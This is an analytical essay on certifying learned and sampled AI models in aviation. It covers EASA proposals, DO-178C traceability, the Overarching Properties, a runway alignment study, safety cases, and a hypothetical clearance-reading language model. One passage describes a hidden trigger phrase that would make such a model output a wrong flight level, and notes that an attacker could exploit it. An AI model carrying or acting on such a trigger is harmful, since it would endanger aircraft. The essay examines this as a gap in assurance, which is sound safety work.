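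EASA's own rule is at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It presents the notice as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA will extend it to generative AI later. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, in September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued a second proposal to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

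The concept papers are more forward-looking and aren't binding. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The announcement lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems as additions. It doesn't mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA explicitly includes them. According to the post, EASA would accept purchased models only under strict limits on how critical their function may be. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, had already included language models, as an example of hybrid AI, in the technology for which EASA planned guidance.

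| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Kinds of AI | Generative models | Limit on use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft, due 31 December | Supervised learning, frozen model | Not mentioned | Assurance level C at most |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed, responses awaited | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Left for later | AI Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Included, according to the blog post | AI Levels up to 3, with stricter limits for purchased models |

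EASA's 2024 concept paper ruled out levels A and B for the first applications, though research at those levels continues. The FAA-sponsored research report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies broader criteria called the Overarching Properties to a level A function, but it is not an approval.

Two ideas in Proposed Issue 03 could affect whether the clearance reader can be certified. One is credit for a *net safety benefit*. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA might lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set floor. If trials showed that crews misunderstand fewer clearances with the reader than without it, they could justify a reduction from level C to level D, which would remove the objectives that require the missing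 trace. This reduction would be possible only if the floor is no higher than D, and the applicant would need a good measurement of how often crews misunderstand clearances today.

The other is *shadow operations*, in which a system collects evidence by running on real traffic without affecting it. An airline would be doing this if it stored the reader's answers without showing them to pilots. Under Proposed Issue 03, that evidence might count towards approval.

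### The first European approvals

EASA has for some time expected to approve its first learned system. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) quotes Guillaume Soudain, the agency's AI programme manager, as saying that its framework would allow a first approval in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois suggested that the first might be a system that warns pilots of a runway overrun, followed by one that detects other aircraft.

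There is no sign that EASA has granted either approval. In its September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific directors of civil aviation, EASA listed its guidance, its proposed rule and its research, but no approved system. If it had recently approved its first, it would probably have told that audience. Even if granted, neither approval would be much of a precedent for generated text, because an overrun warning and a detected aircraft are both outputs of a fixed kind.

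A project with Lufthansa Group comes closer. The agenda of EASA's 2025 AI conference, EASA (2025), lists a 28 August session on an "LLM-based troubleshooting assistant" that the two organisations had investigated under an innovation partnership contract. Waller's slides list troubleshooting support under aircraft maintenance, so the users would be mechanics on the ground. The agenda gives no findings, and the project is not among the deliverables EASA listed a year later, so applicants can't yet cite any conclusions from it.

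The conference programme suggests that EASA thinks of the assistant as a tool, because one of the Lufthansa speakers joined a panel later the same day on AI-based tools inside approved aviation organisations. EASA asks whether somebody independently verifies a tool's output. A mechanic can often do that, for instance by testing a suspect valve before replacing it. The check is weaker if the true cause is missing from the assistant's list, because the mechanic may then test only the listed parts.

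Lufthansa's IT subsidiary has also had outsiders examine an AI maintenance assistant, which may or may not be the same product. Computer & Automation's *How legally compliant is AI in maintenance?* reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the risk specialist Calvin Risk assessed the assistant's compliance with the EU's AI Act. Whether an aviation authority would accept the assistant's output is a separate question.

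### Cars and medical devices

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Like DO-178C, it calls for trace links and structural coverage, with more work required as risk rises from ASIL A to ASIL D (the strictest). ISO added a document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, also lists a draft, ISO 22440, that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

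The larger difference is legal. In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no agency has to approve the software before sale. A carmaker can therefore put a learned model on the road without first persuading a regulator that its evidence can replace a trace link. If the model proves dangerous, the government can order a recall, but the cars will already be in use.

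Medical devices are closer to aviation, because regulators review many of them before sale. IEC 62304, the main standard for their software, requires developers to trace system requirements to software requirements, tests and risk controls. It does not require structural coverage. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also looks at how well the finished device performs, such as the share of tumours an image-reading program finds in a clinical study. Statistical evidence about a learned model is therefore routine in medicine, and the FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI.

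Some of these devices produce output much more complex than a flight level. GE's TrueFidelity, which the FDA cleared in 2019, uses a neural network to construct CT images. Each image has hundreds of thousands of pixels and no single correct version, but engineers can still judge it, for example by scanning a test object whose contents they know. TrueFidelity is a useful precedent for systems with open-ended output, but not for systems that sample their output, because its network is meant to reconstruct the patient's scan rather than draw one of several possible images.

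The FDA has less of a record on language models. In October 2023 it said it had authorised no device that used generative AI or a large language model, though that statement doesn't cover any later authorisations. In November 2024 it asked an advisory committee how to regulate such devices over their lifetime.

Aviation could borrow one of the FDA's procedures, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker of a model describes in advance the changes it intends to make and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. At the aviation panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation called for regulators and industry to define a mechanism of this kind for periodic updates. A plan for the clearance reader might require every new version to pass a test on 30,000 newly recorded clearances.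 The airline would still have to collect the recordings, but it would not have to renegotiate the method each time.

Sampled models are already used in approved products where nobody relies on them for safety. Volkswagen began adding ChatGPT to the voice assistant in its cars in 2024. European authorities approve those cars before sale, but the safety case for the brakes and steering doesn't depend on the chatbot's answers. In aviation terms, the chatbot would be at level E. The clearance reader can't be approved on that basis, because a wrong flight level can put the aircraft in the path of another.

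## The objection that adapted traceability is incoherent

Regulators can agree to accept new evidence in place of old, but some of the new evidence may be unable to do the old evidence's job. The objection has three premises:

1. Trace links and structural coverage give confidence because people wrote the software's behaviour piece by piece and can give a reason for each piece.
2. Nobody wrote a sampled model's behaviour. It comes from training, and nobody can give a reason for any single weight.
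3. The adapted evidence, such as links from weights to recordings or coverage of neurons, keeps the old names but loses what made the old evidence informative.

If all three are true, adapted trace links can't reveal unintended behaviour, so an adapted regime that requires them for that purpose would be incoherent.

Probability theory offers a way to test the third premise. Evidence changes an assessor's odds that the software has no unintended behaviour as follows:

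new odds = old odds × P(evidence | no unintended behaviour) / P(evidence | unintended behaviour)

Suppose an assessor is 80 percent sure (odds of 4 to 1) that the altitude alerter contains no stray code. Suppose also that the requirements-based tests reach full coverage 95 percent of the time without stray code and 10 percent of the time with it. Full coverage then multiplies the odds by 9.5, and the assessor becomes about 97 percent sure. For the clearance reader, one recording gives full coverage whether or not training has left an unwanted preference in the model. The multiplier is therefore 1, and an assessor who was 80 percent sure that the model had no such preference is still 80 percent sure. Neuron coverage seems to be little better as evidence, since it rose almost as much for harmless noise as for errors.

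Other adapted evidence passes this test. If the team released weights trained on an outdated set of recordings, the version records would show that mistake, though not the reader's bias toward flight level 240 on Northair flights. A random test of 30,000 clearances doesn't depend on the first premise, because a wrong level counts as an error whether or not a person wrote the behaviour that produced it.

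### Who holds the objection, and two weaker claims

Cofer comes close to the first two premises when he calls traceability objectives irrelevant to learned models. He argues that a network's layers, neurons and weights, and the lines of code that run it, don't represent design choices traceable to a specific requirement. But he concludes that other evidence should replace the trace. For small networks, he would accept mathematical proof or extremely dense testing, even at level A.

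Zietsman, in the June 2026 paper on specification completeness, argues that aviation's requirements cannot transfer to AI systems themselves, because requirements do not specify the weights and sampling prevents repeatable tests. The second reason is weaker, because a team can make tests repeatable with suitable software and a temperature of zero. Zietsman would instead apply the requirements to the documents that instruct a model. A reviewer could trace the sentence "write exactly five fields" in the clearance reader's standing instructions to a requirement, and could also find sentences that trace to none. But Zietsman concedes that a complete document can't control what a model does when it runs. The trace would usefully show what the team told the model to do, but it would not show what the model does.

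People sometimes confuse this objection with the complaint that the evidence is impractical or too expensive to produce. Butler and Finelli showed that testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is impractical, and Bezzecchi and colleagues worry that preparing separate evidence for American and European regulators could make learned systems uneconomic. Others hold that the evidence is possible but that no standard describes it yet. EASA's proposed rule leaves generative AI for later, and Cofer pointed in 2023 to the industry committee's work on guidance.

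If the objection is right, neither more money nor an agreed standard would help. Even a cheap, standardised trace from weights to recordings would look the same for a model with the Northair preference as for one without it.

### Judging evidence by its purpose

One reply is that regulators should ask what each piece of evidence is for and accept anything that serves the same purpose. Somebody then has to write the purposes down. The FAA began this work with a workshop in December 2015, and the resulting group reduced the aims of certification to three *Overarching Properties*. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the definitions, which amount to the following:

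| Property | What the applicant must show |
| --- | --- |
| Intent | The written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people responsible for it need |
| Correctness | The product does what the record says, under foreseeable operating conditions |
| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the record doesn't require has no unacceptable impact |

The people responsible include safety assessors and regulators, and an impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

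The three properties don't mention trace links or coverage. Developers who refine requirements through several layers must show how each layer agrees with the one above, but the layers are optional, so a learned model isn't disqualified for lacking low-level requirements. Holloway warns that, except in unrealistically simple cases, there is no trustworthy way to compare a finished product directly with its top-level requirements. This warning matters less for the clearance reader's error limit, because a random test makes that comparison and can support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

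Innocuity exists because of ordinary software, where developers often reuse a component but need only some of its functions. They also add derived requirements, such as averaging the alerter's readings. Conventional certification already allows such additions if they do no harm, so the objection's first premise overstates how strict the old regime is. Regulators have also approved ACAS X, which uses a computer-generated table of advice, though a reviewer can at least recompute each entry.

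The properties are not official guidance, and Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown them to be sufficient. Since 2016, doubters have been challenged to describe a product that has all three properties but still shouldn't be approved, and nobody had done so by 2019.

### A level A network that steers on the runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study the FAA published in July 2026, applies the properties to a hypothetical system. Saswata Paul and colleagues at GE chose a function that keeps an aircraft's nose pointed along the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each send pictures to a separate unit, where a small neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between them. A filter in each unit blocks pictures unlike the training data. The flight management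 system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

The argument for intent depends on correct, complete and verifiable requirements, and on training data that suit the expected operating conditions. The argument for correctness requires the team to verify the network with data the developers have not used, once after training and again on the aircraft's computer.

Innocuity was harder because, as Paul and colleagues explain, it isn't always possible to identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements. Their argument has these steps:

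1. Safety assessors identify every way in which the network component could contribute to unacceptable harm. A wrong estimate counts even if the network is as accurate as anyone expected.
2. For each item, there is a requirement that deals with it, either on the component itself or on the equipment that uses its output.
3. Therefore no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

A network can't detect its own errors on unfamiliar images, so the team required the flight management system to signal a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

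This partly answers the objection, because the list in step 1 can describe outputs and leave out their causes. Any odd preferences the network has learned can affect the autopilot only through a missing or wrong estimate, so the assessors don't need to know what those preferences are.

Step 2 is less secure, because the alarm works only if the networks disagree. Suppose each unit makes a dangerous error in 1 landing in 1,000. If the errors are independent, all three units will be wrong together once in a billion landings. If a tenth of the errors have a cause that affects all three cameras, such as darkness, all three will be wrong together once in 10,000 landings, and their estimates may agree too closely to trigger the alarm. The network's measured error was four to six times as high at night as in other light, so darkness is a realistic concern. Paul and colleagues offer the three units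 only as a simple illustration, and they list the failure probability of learned models among the open questions. They also note that it is hard to prove the list in step 1 complete.

The study gives the structure of an argument but not the evidence needed to complete it, and it covers only networks trained by supervised learning. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists other trials, including one of a network that monitored the battery in a backup power supply. The researchers established innocuity, but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were. Innocuity can depend mainly on the equipment around a network, which engineers understand much better than the network itself. It can therefore be easier to show than intent or correctness, whereas the objection would lead one to expect it to be the hardest of the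 three.

### Is the clearance reader harmless?

For the clearance reader, people can review intent much as they review other requirements, by asking whether the five fields, the operational design domain and the error limit are what pilots need. The random test provides most of the evidence for correctness. For innocuity, suppose that constrained decoding allows only five fields or "not understood". The assessors can then start from what the pilot might see:

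| Unintended behaviour | What the pilot could see | What limits the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favouring 240 on Northair flights | A wrong level | The error limit and the pilot's own hearing |
| Completing a call that static cut short | A value the controller never gave | The same, plus tests with interrupted calls |
| Translating Portuguese | Nothing, unless it changes a field | The restriction on output |
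| Something nobody has thought of | A wrong, missing or late value | The error limit, the limit on blocked outputs and a timer |

The assessors can fill in the last row, which should be impossible according to the objection, because the model can act only through five short fields. They also don't have to show that unintended behaviour never causes an error. If a wrong level is a major failure condition, the safety assessment allows 10⁻⁵ undetected errors per hour, so rarer errors don't compromise it.

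This argument has a gap, because a failure rate depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose the model always writes flight level 100 when a call contains an odd phrase that turns up once in ten million clearances. A random test of 30,000 clearances has a 0.3 percent chance of including the phrase, which hardly affects the average error rate. But someone who knew the phrase could transmit it on a busy frequency. In conventional code, the branch that responds to the phrase would show up as a coverage gap. Holloway's definition of a safety assessment includes threats, so assessors can't ignore this case just because it is rare in normal traffic. A checker could block an absurd level, but a plausible one would probably pass.

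Open-ended output causes more trouble. Suppose the reader also wrote the pilot a one-sentence explanation in its own words. It might write that there is no traffic below when the controller did not say so. The assessors could list "a misleading sentence" as a failure condition, which would cover every case, but two pilots might disagree about whether a given sentence is misleading. They could instead list particular false statements, which are easier to recognise, but they would never finish the list. Setting the temperature to zero would make the sentence repeatable but would not improve either list. The innocuity argument therefore depends heavily on narrow output, and it gives little support to a system that writes free text where a misleading sentence could do serious harm.

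### Writing the argument down

The applicant can also set out the reasoning in full in a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as a developer's organised argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The broader term, *assurance case*, also covers claims about other properties. Rushby suggests that a committee writing a standard in effect constructs a generic safety case, but generally doesn't formulate or record the argument. An applicant with a new kind of software can't rely on that argument and has to supply one.

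Once the argument is on paper, an incoherent step is easier to find. Holloway and Graydon use the term *warrant* for the reason that evidence supports a conclusion. Three warrants for the clearance reader might be:

| Evidence | Conclusion | Warrant | Does it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every training recording traces to a requirement | The reader has no unwanted preferences | Relevant recordings teach only relevant behaviour | No, as the Northair preference shows |
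| The tests activated every neuron | The tests are complete | An active neuron has shown everything it can do | No |
| 30,000 random clearances without an error | At most 1 wrong level in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence | The tests were independent and resembled service | Possibly, if the team can show it |

An applicant who only had to tick a box marked "traceability" might never have to defend the first warrant.

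A team can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, recalled that the aircraft's safety case had produced a lot of paper declaring it safe but had missed obvious risks. He listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the safety case's faults, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that it was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". His review recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" instead.

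Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, studied safety cases while advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In the resulting paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she opposed basing US regulation on them. Her first concern was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a system safety mailing list, she argued that a required process avoids this problem because the developer doesn't choose what to show the regulator.

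Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that developers write them only at the end of a project, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, calls it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in a review of her paper, called this statement bold. The comparison is weak evidence because offshore drilling differs from other industries in much more than how it is regulated.

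The clearance reader's team could easily make this mistake. Its test of 30,000 clearances might produce three wrong levels after the airline has announced a launch date. When the team reviews the errors, one recording seems too noisy to belong in the operational design domain, the transcript of another is arguable, and a pilot would surely have noticed the third error. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but together they remove all three errors from the count. With the errors included, the test supports an upper limit on the error rate of only about 2.6 in 10,000, so the reader has not met its requirement.

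No regulator has yet settled on a required process for a sampled model, so Leveson's remedy isn't available. The team can still borrow part of it by fixing the sample size, the acceptance rule and the domain boundaries before the test, and by letting people outside the project judge disputed recordings. It can also pay someone to attack the argument. Paul and colleagues cite researchers who used *defeaters*, or stated reasons for doubt, to examine arguments about learned systems. One defeater for the clearance reader would be that the training and test recordings came from the same control centre.

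### What DO-178C's own record supports

Supporters of adapted evidence can also reply that nobody has proved the old evidence works. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012), Holloway wrote that software error had not been blamed for any fatal commercial aircraft accident. He considered this strong empirical evidence that the standard works, although little of its text explains why it should. The later Boeing 737 MAX crashes don't show that DO-178C failed to produce correct software, because the software did what its requirements allowed.

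The record contains little justification for structural coverage. The committee behind the 1992 edition wanted tests to explore all the logic in level A software, but considered exhaustive methods impractical. It compromised on MC/DC, drawing on three aircraft programmes that had adapted a method for testing hardware. For levels B and C, the published rationale is little more than the committee's view that the weaker measures were sufficient. According to Holloway and Graydon, members of the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less about why, and least about which levels the objectives should apply to.

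In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway call the argument that aviation's good safety record shows its software standard works "unconvincing". Careful developers might comply with the standard and produce safe software without the standard causing the safety. Nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and measuring it would be difficult because assessors vary in leniency and many applications have too few operating hours to reveal very rare failures. A standard that worked for past systems might also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

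The objection's first premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Trace links and coverage do find stray code, but nobody has established how much they contribute to aviation's safety. This uncertainty does little to support the adapted evidence, though. People wrote almost all the software behind aviation's good safety record, so that record doesn't carry over to a sampled model. And without knowing which parts of the regime keep aircraft safe, nobody can predict what will happen when a regulator gives some of them up. Graydon and Holloway warn that a seemingly harmless change could disrupt whatever has kept aircraft safe.

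Operators could build a sampled model its own service record, starting with uses where mistakes do little harm. Suppose a hundred aircraft each use the clearance reader for 3,000 hours in a year, and no pilot accepts a wrong level. By the zero-failure formula, those 300,000 hours would support a limit of 10⁻⁵ undetected errors per hour, the tolerable rate for a major failure condition. Unlike the test of 30,000 clearances, this evidence would not depend on assuming how many errors pilots miss.

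It would be expensive because unnoticed errors go unreported, so someone would have to compare about 3 million confirmed clearances with the recordings, a hundred times as many as in the original test. For a catastrophic failure condition, the same fleet would need 10,000 years. If the supplier replaced the model after six months, the team could not simply add the two half-years together.
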